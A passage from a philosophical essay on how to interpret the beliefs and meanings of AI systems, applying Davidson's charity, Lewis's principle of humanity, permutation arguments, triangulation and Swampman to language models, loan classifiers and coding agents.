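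Al-Khalfa lists eight sentences that the speaker accepts and four things that he knows, and counts how many of the sentences express something he knows. The count is four if "Jones" stands for the butcher and six if it stands for Smith. It is higher for Smith because the speaker accepts everything about him twice, once as "this guy is raking leaves" and once as "Jones is raking leaves". Reading "Jones" as Smith also turns the speaker's mistaken sentence "Jones is this guy" into the trivial truth that Smith is Smith.

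The problem gets worse as the speaker learns more about Smith. Suppose a painter has asked the speaker to memorise every detail of Jones's appearance, and the speaker spends the day studying Smith by mistake. Each new fact about Smith counts twice, so three new facts bring the score to twelve to seven in Smith's favour. But studying the wrong man for a day shouldn't change whom a name stands for.

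An obvious repair is to count the facts that the speaker's sentences express, so that saying the same thing twice adds nothing to the score. Taking "Jones" to refer to the butcher then scores seven, and taking it to refer to Smith scores five. But suppose the speaker has another phrase for the butcher, such as "that guy", which already expresses everything the speaker knows about him. Then no knowledge is lost if "Jones" refers to Smith, and both interpretations score seven. "Jones" could refer to anything without lowering the score. Exchanging the referents of "Jones" and "this guy" also produces a tie.

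Williamson holds that a whole community settles what its words mean, but if we count sentences, a misinformed minority can still change the meaning of a name in a day. Al-Khalfa imagines a hundred speakers who each know ten facts about the butcher. Thirty of them have made the confused speaker's mistake, and each of these thirty has learned a hundred facts about Smith. Double counting gives the Smith reading 3,000 extra points, while everyone's knowledge of the butcher gives the other reading only about 1,000.

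As Al-Khalfa notes, all these objections apply equally to maximising true belief, because the totals stay the same when we count true beliefs instead. They show that we can't fix reference by counting, but they are less damaging to a view like Jackman's, on which we ask which beliefs the speaker would give up. If he learned of the mix-up, he would presumably withdraw "Jones is raking leaves" and keep "Jones is the butcher I met at the market", however many details he had memorised.

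Language models can easily end up in the confused speaker's position. If a chemist and a famous footballer have the same name, a model may merge them, and most of what it has learned under that name will be about the footballer. An interpreter who counts true beliefs will conclude that the model means the footballer, even when a user has asked about the chemist's research.

### The errors we would have made

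Richard Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity* in 1973. He thought the point of interpreting people was to predict what they would do. We can't see someone's beliefs and desires in advance, but we know how our own fit together, so we should ascribe to others what we would think and want in their position. Siantonas gives an example of a translation this rules out, on which a man wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. The translation is useless because we would have no idea what he was going to do next. The principle also sensibly lets us ascribe a belief in a flat earth to the people Aristotle argued against, since many of us would have agreed with them if we had only their evidence.

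Lewis gave a more exact version, which Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, quotes. There should be some common method M for forming beliefs from evidence such that, approximately,

M(our evidence) = our beliefs, and M(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs.

M includes the opinions a person starts with before having any evidence. Lewis set a similar requirement for desires, and thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would make no sense to us. The formula doesn't require Karl's beliefs to be true. If his evidence has been bad enough, he could be wrong about almost everything we ask him.

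The principle of humanity gives less guidance about creatures that are not much like us. Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires from ours. It is hard even to say what being in a language model's position would involve. Nobody has read trillions of words without ever having seen or touched anything, and we have little idea what a person who had would believe.

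Robbie Williams's *Reply to Critics* (2021) proposes a rule that doesn't depend on resemblance to us. Under this rule, the correct interpretation is the one on which the agent is most responsive to reasons. This allows for false beliefs, because misleading evidence can give a person good reasons to believe something false. But people often reason badly. A gambler who has seen red come up six times in a row puts his savings on black, probably because he thinks black is due, which is a well-known fallacy. If we had to choose the interpretation that made him most rational, we might conclude that he had secretly learned something about the wheel, or that he wanted to lose his money. Either could be true of a particular gambler, but we shouldn't accept either explanation just because it makes him more reasonable.

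Philosophers often attribute this kind of view to Lewis, but Elliott argues that this is a mistake. Lewis thought that, as a matter of common sense, we credit people with "a modicum of rationality" and expect them to fall short of the ideal. So the best interpretation of the gambler may well include the fallacy. On Elliott's account, Lewis also cared first about *fit*. The contents we assign to a person's inner states have to match what typically causes those states and what they typically lead to, including what they would lead to if the person received different evidence. For example, a man who would run away if he saw a clown is afraid of clowns even if he never sees one. Considerations of humanity mainly break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Elliott also reads Lewis as taking beliefs to be real inner states that cause behaviour, and so sees little value in calling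 him an interpretationist.

The principle of humanity, Williams's rule and Lewis's view as Elliott presents it all imply that someone with good evidence will mostly believe truths, because good evidence usually points to the truth. This explains why Davidson's assumption works so well with ordinary people talking about rabbits and rain. But it gives no reason to expect mostly true beliefs from someone with bad evidence.

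### The permutation argument

A more basic problem with relying on truth is that, for any interpretation of a language, we can construct others that assign completely different objects to its words but make exactly the same sentences true.

Let D be the set of all the things the speaker talks about. A *permutation* π of D gives each thing in D a partner, also in D, so that everything is the partner of exactly one thing. Let I be an interpretation that assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. We can now define a new interpretation, J:

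- for each name n, J(n) = π(I(n));
- for each predicate F, J(F) = {π(d) : d ∈ I(F)};
- for each two-place relation R, J(R) = {(π(d), π(e)) : (d, e) ∈ I(R)}.

Suppose that Felix is a cat and that his partner is a dog called Rex. On the new interpretation, "Felix" refers to Rex, and "is asleep" applies to the partners of sleeping things. So "Felix is asleep" is true if Rex is the partner of something that is asleep, and he is if and only if Felix is asleep. In general,

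Fn is true on J ⇔ π(I(n)) ∈ J(F) ⇔ I(n) ∈ I(F) ⇔ Fn is true on I.

The middle step works because no two things share a partner. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these sentences keep their truth values as well. "Everything is F" also keeps its truth value, because everything is the partner of something, and so J(F) contains all of D if and only if I(F) does. We can extend this step by step to sentences of any complexity. We can also apply the same method to what each predicate would cover in every possible situation involving these objects. Each sentence then has the same truth value under both interpretations in all of those situations, including the actual one.

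In the swapped-animals example, the two readings had different scores because the interpreter changed only two words. If she adjusts the other words as well, she can keep the score the same. Suppose there are as many cats as dogs. She pairs each cat with a dog, treats everything else as its own partner, and starts from the swapped reading, on which the model's word "dog" means *cat*. On the permuted reading, "dog" applies to the partners of cats, which are dogs. "Purr" applies to the partners of things that purr, including dogs whose partners purr. "Dogs often purr" is still true, but now it is about dogs. The other nine sentences keep their truth values in the same way. The model again scores eight out of ten, so we can't tell from the score whether its word "dog" stands for cats or for dogs.

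Maximising knowledge helps with this only if we distinguish facts finely enough. "Felix is asleep" and "Rex is the partner of something asleep" are true in exactly the same situations. If we treat them as one fact, anyone who knows either knows both, and the two readings tie again.

Davidson accepted that nothing settles what a speaker's words refer to. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, objects that this doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Davidson also needed to assume that if one interpretation fits all the relevant evidence, any permutation of it will fit equally well. But an interpretation has to help explain what people do, as well as make the right sentences true.

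Jackman imagines a perfect duplicate of the Earth in a parallel universe. We could interpret everything someone says as being about the duplicates of the things around him. Suppose a man walks into a room, sees a cat on a mat, and says so. On the permuted reading, he has commented on a cat in another universe, which is strange. We could explain this by saying that he formed a belief about that cat as he came in, but it is at least as strange for him to suddenly form such a belief. If we then say that he can see the other cat, we need to explain how, and we have nothing comparable to the research on vision that explains how people see the cats in front of them.

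### What could rule out the permuted readings

Jackman's example suggests that we should look at causes, because the cat in the room caused the man to speak and its duplicate didn't. Davidson replied that we can permute causation too. If someone requires "cat" to refer to whatever causes people to say "cat", we can reinterpret "causes" along with the other words, and the permuted reading will meet the requirement. Jackman thinks this misunderstands why causes matter. We take people to be talking about the things that cause their perceptions because that is how we make sense of what they do. A permuted notion of causation makes less sense of their behaviour, so it isn't an acceptable substitute.

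This is a good reply when the speaker has eyes, but it is harder to apply to a text-only model. A user's question and a lot of earlier text cause the model to output "Dogs often purr." To bring any animals into the explanation, we would have to ask what caused people to write that text.

Another way to exclude permuted readings is to prefer *natural* properties, which mark real similarities between things and can figure in explanations. Being green is fairly natural, while the standard example of an unnatural property is being "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Lewis thought we should presume that people don't expect emeralds to be grue. Williams derives a similar preference from his own rule. On a permuted reading, a speaker explains what she sees with properties such as *being the partner of something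 that purrs*, which explain nothing. This makes her hypotheses worse than on the ordinary reading, and therefore makes her less responsive to reasons, so Williams's interpreter rejects the permuted reading.

Williams discusses an objection from Imogen Dickie. Sally watches some red balls turn upwards and concludes that red balls always do, but an invisible demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet at whim. The balls' colour doesn't explain how they move, so the ordinary reading of "red" seems to have no advantage over a permuted one. Yet Sally can surely think about the ball she is watching. Williams answers that Sally's explanation, though false, is a good explanation of the data available to her because it is simple, predicts what she has seen, and uses the right sort of property. He admits that this depends on whether a property could be fit for use in explanations in one possible world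 and not in another. If he is right, misleading evidence makes a speaker wrong without changing what she is thinking about.

Naturalness doesn't always single out one interpretation of an AI system, because several may be about equally natural. Suppose a program reads loan applications and labels some of them "high risk". The label might stand for people who are likely to default, people who resemble past defaulters, or people whom the bank's staff would have turned down. These are all fairly ordinary properties, and they largely overlap in the training data. Similarly, when a language model outputs "Iceland is cold", we could take it to have a belief about Iceland or one about what people write about Iceland. Language models are currently an unusual case, and according to Elliott, Lewis expected that such cases would often have no definite answer. Our everyday understanding of each other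 developed for predicting other people, and it was never much use for puzzle cases.

### A model that learned from falsehoods

Researchers already train models on invented documents to give them particular false beliefs. Imagine that a developer goes much further, and pays writers to produce a whole corpus in which most of the articles about the world's countries are false. A model trained on it consistently produces these six sentences:

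1. Iceland is hot.
2. Most of Iceland is desert.
3. Iceland exports natural gas.
4. The official language of Iceland is Arabic.
5. The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik.
6. Iceland is in the North Atlantic.

The writers made up the first four sentences, which by coincidence are all true of Qatar. The last two are true of Iceland. The rules for interpretation now lead to different conclusions about what the model believes when it outputs the first sentence.

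| Rule | What the model believes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Truth maximisation | Qatar is hot. | Four of the sentences are true of Qatar and only two of Iceland. |
| Humanity | Iceland is hot. | We would think so if we had read only these articles. |
| Rationality maximisation | Iceland is hot. | The model's evidence supports it. |
| Knowledge maximisation | Possibly only that the articles describe Iceland as hot. | The model can't know anything about Iceland's climate from these articles. |
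| Siantonas's rule | Iceland is hot. | Believing what one reads is normally a good way to get knowledge. |

Truth maximisation gives the worst answer, for the same reason that it picked out Ceres. It also does badly with the articles whose falsehoods fit no real country, because there the interpreter can't find a reading that makes the model mostly right. The most natural description is that the model has many beliefs about those countries and that most are false, but someone who agreed with Davidson about the flat earth might have to say that it has no beliefs about them.

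Knowledge maximisation also gives an odd answer. Even the sentence about Reykjavik may not express knowledge, since the model got it from a source that is usually wrong. If so, the model's sentences about "Iceland" express no knowledge whether we interpret the word as Iceland or as Qatar. But the model could know a lot about what the articles say. An interpreter who maximises knowledge therefore has a reason to treat a badly misinformed system as a well-informed one whose beliefs are all about documents.

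Siantonas proposed interpreting people as having the best *dispositions* to know, partly to deal with a similar difficulty about a brain in a vat. Someone who checks the departure boards at a station will generally know more about the trains than someone who eavesdrops on the staff, even if the boards are occasionally wrong. On this rule, the brain in a vat has plenty of ordinary beliefs about an external world, many of them false. Applied to the model, the rule gives it false beliefs about Iceland, but this result depends on what conditions we regard as normal for the model. Believing what one reads is a good policy when most texts are accurate, but this model has never had an accurate text to read. We could base normal conditions on other language models, most of which learned from better text, but only if they are the right ones to compare it with.

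Humanity and rationality maximisation agree about Iceland's climate but can disagree elsewhere. Suppose the corpus contains a thousand copies of one careless article claiming that Iceland has no rivers, and a single careful article describing several. The model outputs that Iceland has no rivers. Repetition often persuades people even when they know it all comes from one source, so under humanity we can say that the model believes the claim and has made a mistake typical of humans. An interpreter who maximises rationality has to look for an interpretation that makes the model more rational. She might decide that the model took the copies to be separate reports, or that it was only reporting the most common claim.

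We can also test some of these verdicts. Suppose we show the model a year of temperature readings from Reykjavik, all of them low. If it believes that Iceland is hot, the readings conflict with that belief, so it ought to change its mind or question them. If its word "Iceland" stands for Qatar, or if its beliefs are only about what the articles say, then low temperatures in Reykjavik are no reason to withdraw the first sentence. If the model did withdraw it, we would have a reason to prefer the interpretation on which it had a false belief about Iceland. Jackman's weighting and Lewis's requirement of fit both allow this kind of evidence, which the original score of four to two leaves out.

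### What interpreters would come to know

Cappelen and Dever suspect that the existing rules are too closely fitted to human beings. In Kripke's account of names, for example, someone names an object, and later speakers use the name intending to refer to whatever the people they learned it from referred to. A loan program may have no such intentions. We could drop the parts that apply only to humans, but there are many ways to do so, and each gives a different rule. Cappelen and Dever also take seriously the possibility that an AI system's states get their contents by a rule quite unlike any that applies to us.

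They suggest choosing between rules by asking what interpreters would come to know. They keep Williamson's idea that knowledge matters, but count the interpreter's knowledge instead of the speaker's. If the loan program is reliable and a bank clerk takes "high risk" to mean that an applicant is likely to default, she can learn from the program who is likely to default. She would learn much less that she could use if she took the label to stand for some complicated pattern in people's postcodes and spending. So we have a reason to prefer a rule on which the label is about defaulting.

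This has the advantage of not requiring the program to know anything. But for the same reason, it can't show whether the program has beliefs. We learn the temperature from a thermometer, which doesn't believe anything. Another difficulty is that interpreters want to know different things. The clerk wants to know who will repay the bank, while someone investigating the bank for discrimination wants to know whom its staff used to turn down. Each might learn most by reading the label differently, but it would be surprising if the label's content depended on who read it.

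The model with the false corpus is harder still. Nobody could learn about Iceland's climate by trusting it. An interpreter could learn what the articles say by treating it as a record of them, so this proposal may lead to the same odd verdict as Williamson's. Counting what she learns about the model itself might avoid this, but we can't start by counting her knowledge that it believes Iceland is hot. She can know this only if the model does believe it, which is what we wanted the rule to settle. Without settling that, she can still find out that the model will advise someone flying to Reykjavik in January to pack light clothes.

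## Evidence from watching a speaker respond to things: Davidson's objection to the Turing test

The interpreter in the swapped-animals example had only ten sentences and could not find out what the model would output when a cat walked past. Davidson thought that lacking this kind of evidence was enough to make the Turing test inadequate as a test of whether a machine can think.

Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. She tries to help him, and the computer is programmed to mislead him. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson thought this prediction was probably right, but that fooling people in a short conversation shows little,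 because all sorts of tricks can work for a while. Akoğlan (2024) describes one such trick in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"). At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, the program PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human, largely because its whimsical manner made its incoherent replies seem like jokes.

### What a typed exchange hides

Davidson agreed with much of Turing's approach. He thought it doesn't matter what a thinker is made of or how it came into the world. If his best friend turned out to have hatched from an egg, or to be made of silicon, he would still believe that his friend could think. He also accepted the test's reliance on outward evidence, since that is the only evidence we have about each other's thoughts.

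Davidson simplified the test by removing the woman and asking the interrogator to decide whether a single object is thinking. Suppose the object answers in good English and seems to know a lot about the world. This can't be luck, so Davidson accepts that thought is responsible for the answers, but it may not be the object's thought. If someone were secretly typing the replies, we would credit that person. Even if nobody is, a programmer who understood English might have given the object rules for connecting words with other words, so that its output makes sense to us. The programmer would then have supplied the meaning, and the object would mean nothing by its output.

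In this test, the object can think only if it means something by its words. For Davidson, the interrogator can't establish that it means anything without working out what in particular it means, which requires knowing how its words are connected with things in the world. With people, we usually take this connection for granted because we know roughly how they learn to talk. If we meet someone whose language nobody can translate, we have to watch what he says as things happen around him. With a machine in another room, the interrogator can't take the connection for granted, and he can't watch how the machine responds to things around it.

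Davidson objects that the Turing test shows the interrogator too little of what is outside the machine, whereas many other critics complain that it ignores what happens inside. He didn't think that opening the machine would solve the problem, either. In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, he argues that a program can explain why a device produces certain marks without settling what the marks are about. A programmer may label part of a program "dog", but the label records what that part means to the programmer.

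In the same essay, Davidson separately argues that nothing can have one belief without having a great many others. Language models meet this requirement much better than earlier computers did. An earlier computer could tell a traveller that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays without any information about what a flight is or where Turin is. Davidson said that someone could in principle add the missing information, and training on trillions of words has added a lot of it. Akoğlan nevertheless concludes that sophisticated language models fail to overcome Davidson's objection to the Turing test. This seems right for a model that handles only text, because a longer conversation gives the interrogator more words but still nothing to compare them with.

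### Triangulation

Davidson's remedy was to bring the object into the open and watch it respond to things that the interrogator can see too. But a response has many causes, and even then it isn't obvious which of them the response is about. When a child says "table" in front of a table, the table reflects light, the light reaches her eyes, and her nerves carry signals to her brain. All of these help cause her to say the word. The nerve signals might seem the most likely answer, since if we could produce them artificially, she would say "table" with no table there.

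In his essay collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) answers that we pick out the cause we share with the child. The child finds tables similar to each other, and so do we. We also find her utterances of "table" similar to each other, and when we look for what goes with them, we notice tables. If we draw one line from the child towards what she is responding to, and another from ourselves towards what we are responding to, the lines cross at the table. The signals in her nerves lie only on her line. Davidson called this *triangulation*, by analogy with finding an object's distance by sighting it from two places.

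An interpreter can also change the cause and see how the speaker responds. In another of Davidson's examples, a speaker says "ratón" whenever a mouse appears, and then says it when he sees a skilfully made mechanical mouse. The interpreter wants to know whether the word also covers toy mice or he has made a mistake, so she shows him the mechanism. If he takes the word back, he had probably made a mistake. If squirrels also make him say "ratón", she was wrong to think it meant *mouse*.

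Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, describes triangulation as a development of charity. The interpreter still assumes that the speaker notices roughly what she would notice in his place, but she doesn't have to count how many of his beliefs come out true under each rival reading. Ellis points out that Davidson then moves from a claim about how interpreters have to proceed to a claim about what beliefs are. Davidson concludes that, in the most basic cases, our beliefs are about the things that cause them. If so, most of our simplest beliefs come out true even if the interpreter follows no rule of maximising truth.

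Davidson also made the much stronger claim that without a second creature there would be no fact about what the first was thinking of, and he thought the two had to communicate in language. He denied that monkeys have beliefs even when they give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and respond to each other's calls by climbing, running or hiding. He thought a believer has to understand that what it thinks may be false, as someone does who expects to find a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. Davidson suggested that we get this idea from talking to each other, but admitted that he didn't know how to show that we couldn't get it any other way. Without such an argument, we can use triangulation to find out what a speaker means and leave open whether a solitary creature could think.

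### Swampman and the need for a history

Even watching a machine respond to things may not be enough to show that its words mean anything. A computer with a camera might output "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in view, simply because someone programmed it to. Davidson compares it with a man who has grown up among "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When he first meets a dog, he calls it a "dog", but the word he learned applies to cogs, so he has made a mistake. The computer has had nothing to do with either animal, and Davidson sees no reason to think that its word means anything.

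Davidson's most famous example is Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and, by pure coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. According to Davidson, Swampman has no thoughts, and he can't recognise anyone because he has never met anyone.

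Davidson is therefore asking for two things, and a speaker can have either without the other.

| Case | Can an interpreter watch it respond to things? | Has it a history of contact with them? |
|---|---|---|
| A friend on a walk with you | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman on his first day | Yes | No |
| A person you know only by letter | No | Yes |
| A machine whose programmer connected its words only with each other | No | No |

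Watching a speaker gives us evidence of what he means, whereas his history is supposed to be part of what makes him mean it. The case for needing some such evidence is strong and doesn't depend on any particular view of belief, but the case for requiring a history is weaker. The cog example shows that a person's past can affect which animal his word stands for, but not that something with no past means nothing. The argument for that relies on Swampman, and many people's intuition about him is the opposite of Davidson's. On Lederman and Mahowald's definition of interpretationism, Swampman has beliefs as soon as he leaves the swamp, since we can predict where he will walk by saying he believes his house is up the hill. In a later essay, Davidson himself said he generally distrusted thought experiments about what we would say in conditions that never arise.

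The requirement is also less severe than it sounds, because Davidson adds in a note that Swampman just needs time to acquire a suitable history. In *Turing's Test*, he similarly says that we can understand an artefact's mind, if it has one, but only after watching it for long enough, because we can't guess its past from how it looks. Copying a trained language model onto a new server doesn't create a Swampman, because the copy has its weights as a result of what happened in training, whereas nothing in Davidson's life shaped the creature in the swamp.

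### Perceptions before beliefs

McGinn would treat the mechanical mouse like the hologram of a cat. He would work out what the speaker perceives before ascribing beliefs or meanings to him. The toy looks like a mouse from where the speaker is standing, so he probably believes a mouse is there. McGinn argues that we don't need charity to ascribe either beliefs about a particular object or beliefs that depend only on shared concepts.

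Thorpe objected that an interpreter can't see anyone else's experiences. In one respect this is less of a problem with a machine, because developers can save every image from its camera and every character of text that reaches it, which nobody can do for a person. But people disagree about whether these systems have experiences at all, and a file of pixel values doesn't show how a scene looks to anything.

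We could adapt McGinn's method by starting from the information that reaches the system. We would still have to change the scene and watch what the system does to find out which parts of that information it uses. We would also need some reason to think its word "mouse" is about mice and not patterns of pixels, which is the problem triangulation was meant to solve. So McGinn's method may free us from assuming that a speaker is mostly right, but we still need to see what the speaker is responding to.

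### Does all thinking need contact with things?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts require causal contact. If nothing connects you with Socrates or with water, you can't think about them. But he accuses Davidson of generalising from these concepts to all concepts. Kuczynski argues that to understand what a leg is, you only have to know what legs do. Suppose you discovered that you were a brain in a vat, receiving the same nerve signals as an ordinary person but from quite different sources. You might conclude that your name "Plato" had never referred to anyone, but you would still know what a leg was and be no worse at mathematics. To someone who insisted that such a brain grasps no propositions, Kuczynski would reply that intelligence must then consist in something other than handling propositions, because a disembodied twin of Einstein is plainly not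 stupid.

Swampman would be a better example for Kuczynski to use against Davidson than the brain in a vat. Davidson's view allows the brain to think about whatever systematically causes its experiences, perhaps the machinery that stimulates it. Swampman has had no contact with anything, yet it is hard to believe that he couldn't add seven and five.

Davidson has a reasonable reply about legs, because he saw no reason to restrict his view to a few kinds of words. Someone who knows what legs do must also know something about bodies, the ground and walking, and at least some of these concepts would need contact with things. Mathematics is more difficult for him. In *Representation and Interpretation* he says all thoughts require a history, and that an artefact can't have thoughts unless it has learned from causal interactions with the world. But his examples, which are thoughts about things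 like stars, squid and sawdust, don't show why thoughts about numbers should need such a history. Kuczynski concedes in a note that Davidson may never have explicitly said that concepts consist in causal connections.

Kuczynski is probably right that a system could do mathematics without contact with physical things, so Davidson's argument doesn't show that a text-only model can't think at all. But the interrogator would still have trouble with most ordinary words. Even if a model has a concept of what legs do, the interrogator may not be able to tell from its sentences alone that it uses the word "leg" to express that concept.

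### The lifelong pen-pal

In *The Turing Test (draft)*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad tells a story about a much harder test. A machine called Christian writes to each of 100 people almost every day for a year. None of them suspects that it is a machine, and a woman called Roseanna falls in love with it. Harnad attributes to Turing the view that if you had written to someone for a lifetime and never had reason to doubt that he understood you, it would be arbitrary to decide he hadn't because you learned he was a machine. We judge each other's minds on the same sort of evidence.

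Davidson could answer that we normally have more evidence than this. We watch each other handle things, and when we can't watch someone, such as a pen-pal, we assume that they grew up among objects and people as we did. Once Roseanna learns that Christian is a machine, she loses her reason for assuming this, so she can change her mind without being prejudiced against silicon.

Christian did have something like an upbringing. Its makers gave it sensors and moving limbs, let it handle objects and deal with the laboratory staff, and only then put it in a dark room with nothing but email. Harnad thinks a machine would need such training to pass the test, because otherwise it couldn't talk sensibly for a lifetime about everything people see, touch and do. If he is right, a long enough correspondence would be good indirect evidence of the history Davidson wanted.

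This inference looks less safe now that language models trained only on text can write convincingly about the smell of rain or the feel of velvet. Harnad himself dismisses GPT as a statistical system that extrapolates from words written by people who do have senses. A lifetime of letters might still expose a weakness that a year of letters wouldn't, but nobody has run that test.

### Knowledge from books

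People also have many beliefs about things they have never encountered. Someone who has only read about guanacos, a South American relative of the camel, may know a lot about them. Davidson allows for this. The reader's beliefs get their content from her other concepts, such as *llama*, *camel*, *animal* and *domesticated*, which eventually connect with things she has encountered directly. Similarly, a historian can't remember the American Civil War but can have many beliefs about it.

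So Davidson requires some direct contact to build on, though not with every subject, and he never says how much is enough. A model trained on photographs of llamas, with guanacos described only in words, would be in something like this reader's position. A text-only model has no such direct contact, unless contact with what people have written about llamas can take its place.

### Sharing a world

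*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) gives a reason for caution that depends less on the speaker's past. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. A simple chatbot gives the same answer. But Bob, unlike the chatbot, knows that Alice asked the question and has some idea of why she wants to know. If she doubts him, he can look at a map, ask someone else or argue the point, none of which the chatbot could do. He learned to talk among people dealing with the same things as he was, and he can still use those things to settle a disagreement.

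Shanahan concludes that a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise its beliefs in response to evidence from that world. This is a requirement for having any such beliefs, not just the one about Burundi. Swampman could meet it on his first day, since he would look at the map if Alice doubted him.

Shanahan, writing about the systems of 2022, distinguished the network, which predicts text, from the larger system around it, which might consult other sources. He thought it made more sense to talk of beliefs when a whole system could check what it said, though he still urged caution. Developers have since given models many more ways to check things, and an observer can watch how a model uses each of them.

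Shanahan worried that a model might output "This is a picture of a dog" because of a kennel in the background. An observer can now check for this as Davidson's interpreter dealt with the mechanical mouse, by showing the system's camera a dog on a beach and then an empty kennel. If the system reports a dog only in the first case, she has good evidence that the dog, not the kennel, causes the output.

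Shanahan discusses SayCan, a robot system that uses a language model to help choose actions. When a user reports a spill, the language model scores possible next steps, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to score which steps are currently possible, and the system combines the two scores to choose an action. If someone takes the sponge away, the robot may do something else, but the language model's score needn't change. We therefore learn about the whole system by watching the robot, but may learn little about the language model within it.

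When a model browses the web, an observer can open the same page, so they certainly share the page. But if the page says that it is snowing in Reykjavik and the model outputs the same, the model may be responding only to the page. To test whether it is keeping track of the weather, the observer could also give it a live view of the city and see what it does when the view and the page conflict.

A code sandbox is an isolated environment in which a model can run programs without affecting anything outside it. When a model outputs a sentence about a file in the sandbox, an observer can open that file. The file is made of text, but it is the thing the sentence is about, not a description of it. This makes programming an unusually good setting for trying Davidson's method on a system that works mainly with text.

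### A failing test, step by step

Suppose a shop's software has a function that takes a percentage off a price. With a price of 200 and a discount of 10 per cent, it should return 180, but it subtracts 10 and returns 190. A test checks the result, and a developer asks an agent to make the test pass. The project also contains an old copy of the pricing file with the same mistake. The observer knows which copy the test uses, but nobody has told the agent.

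| What happens in the sandbox | What the agent does | What the observer can reasonably say |
|---|---|---|
| The test expects 180, gets 190 and fails. | It outputs "The test is failing" and opens the old pricing file. | It uses "failing" for an event that she can also see. |
| The old file subtracts 10, not 10 per cent. | It corrects the line and reruns the test. | It believes that the test uses this file. |
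| The test gets 190 again and fails. | It outputs "The test must use another copy" and searches for one. | It has given up a false belief. |
| The search finds the current file. | It corrects that file and reruns the test. | It believes that the test uses this one. |
| The test gets 180 and passes. | It outputs "The test passes now" and stops. | It uses "passes" for this result and didn't use it for the failures. |

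If the agent had learned from text in which "pass" and "fail" were swapped, the observer would find out almost immediately, without having to collect general statements about tests and count how many came out true on each reading. She could also break the function again and check that the agent's words change with the result.

In the second row, we ascribe a false belief to the agent because this best explains why it edited the old file and then expected a different result. An interpreter determined to ascribe as many true beliefs as possible could say that the agent knew which file was which and was only tidying up. But then it would have had no reason to rerun the test at that point, or to look for another copy when the test failed.

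Davidson discussed a similar scene, invented by Donald Weiss. Arthur, a creature without language, is alone behind one-way mirrors. He heats a piece of metal and hammers it, but it won't bend. He tries again, fails, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised then he had beliefs, but thought Weiss's description took too much for granted. We should be equally careful with the agent, because a short script could try each copy of the file in turn and print the same three sentences. An observer needs to see how the agent copes with other problems before she treats its search as a sign of surprise.

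She can also find out which cause the agent is responding to. Suppose she makes the screen report a failure when the test has passed, and the agent starts editing again. McGinn's interpreter would ascribe the false belief that the test had failed, because a report of failure had reached the agent. Davidson's interpreter could agree, because failed tests normally cause such reports. If every report the agent had ever received had been fake, he would have to reconsider whether the agent's word "failing" was about tests at all. If the agent instead runs the function separately, gets 180, and outputs that the report must be wrong, it is using the report as evidence about the test. That makes it much harder to maintain that its words are only about what appears on the screen.

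By the end of the session, the agent has a short history with these files, held in the transcript. It learned to use the word "test" earlier, in training. If its developers trained it on tasks in which it ran real code, real failing tests helped shape how it uses the word. If they trained it only on text about software, it is more like the person who has read about guanacos. The observer can't tell which from anything in the sandbox and would have to ask the developers.

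## Contact with the world through text

A text-only model has *text-mediated contact* with animals, cities and weather, meaning that it is connected with them through text that people or instruments have produced about them. Davidson doubted that a machine could mean anything by its words if they were connected only with other words. But people were interacting with things in the world when they wrote the text that a model learns from, and its answers may preserve some of that connection.

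### From a church clock to an answer

Suppose that a church clock in a small town is four minutes slow, and that a model outputs "The church clock is four minutes slow" when a user asks about the town. This could come about as follows:

1. *Thing.* The clock falls four minutes behind.
2. *Observer.* A visitor compares it with her watch.
3. *Writer.* She mentions it to a friend, who puts it in his guide to the county.
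4. *Text.* The friend publishes the guide online, and a developer copies it into a training corpus.
5. *Training update.* The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the guide's wording slightly more probable.
6. *Weights.* The weights keep some effect of this adjustment, mixed with the effects of the rest of the corpus.
7. *Output.* The user's question starts a computation with these weights, which gives "four" a high probability at the right place.

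In its simplest form, the update in step 5 is

θ_new = θ + η ∇ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

where θ is the list of weights and P is the probability that the network assigns with those weights. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that raises log P fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The clock doesn't appear in the formula. It makes a difference only because it affected which token comes next in the guide.

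The answer carries information about the clock if the answer would have been different had the clock shown a different time. If the clock had been six minutes fast, the visitor would have noticed that instead, her friend would have written it down, and the training algorithm would have made different words more probable. The connection can fail at any step. The friend may misremember, or someone may repair the clock after the guide comes out. The model may also output the same sentence without any connection to this clock, because travel writers often describe old clocks as slow. The user sees only the sentence, so she can't tell which of these happened.

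People, too, can think about things they know only through text and testimony. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that he can think about Aristotle even though his only causal links with him run through texts and testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make the same point about enriched uranium, which most people have never been near. So a long and indirect causal chain doesn't in itself prevent someone from thinking about a thing. But a text-only model has only indirect links to the world, whereas a reader who learns that Aristotle taught Alexander has met teachers and pupils, and she relies on that experience when she thinks about Aristotle.

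### Words, internal states and beliefs

People who ask whether a language model is "grounded" may want to know

- whether the words it outputs refer to things;
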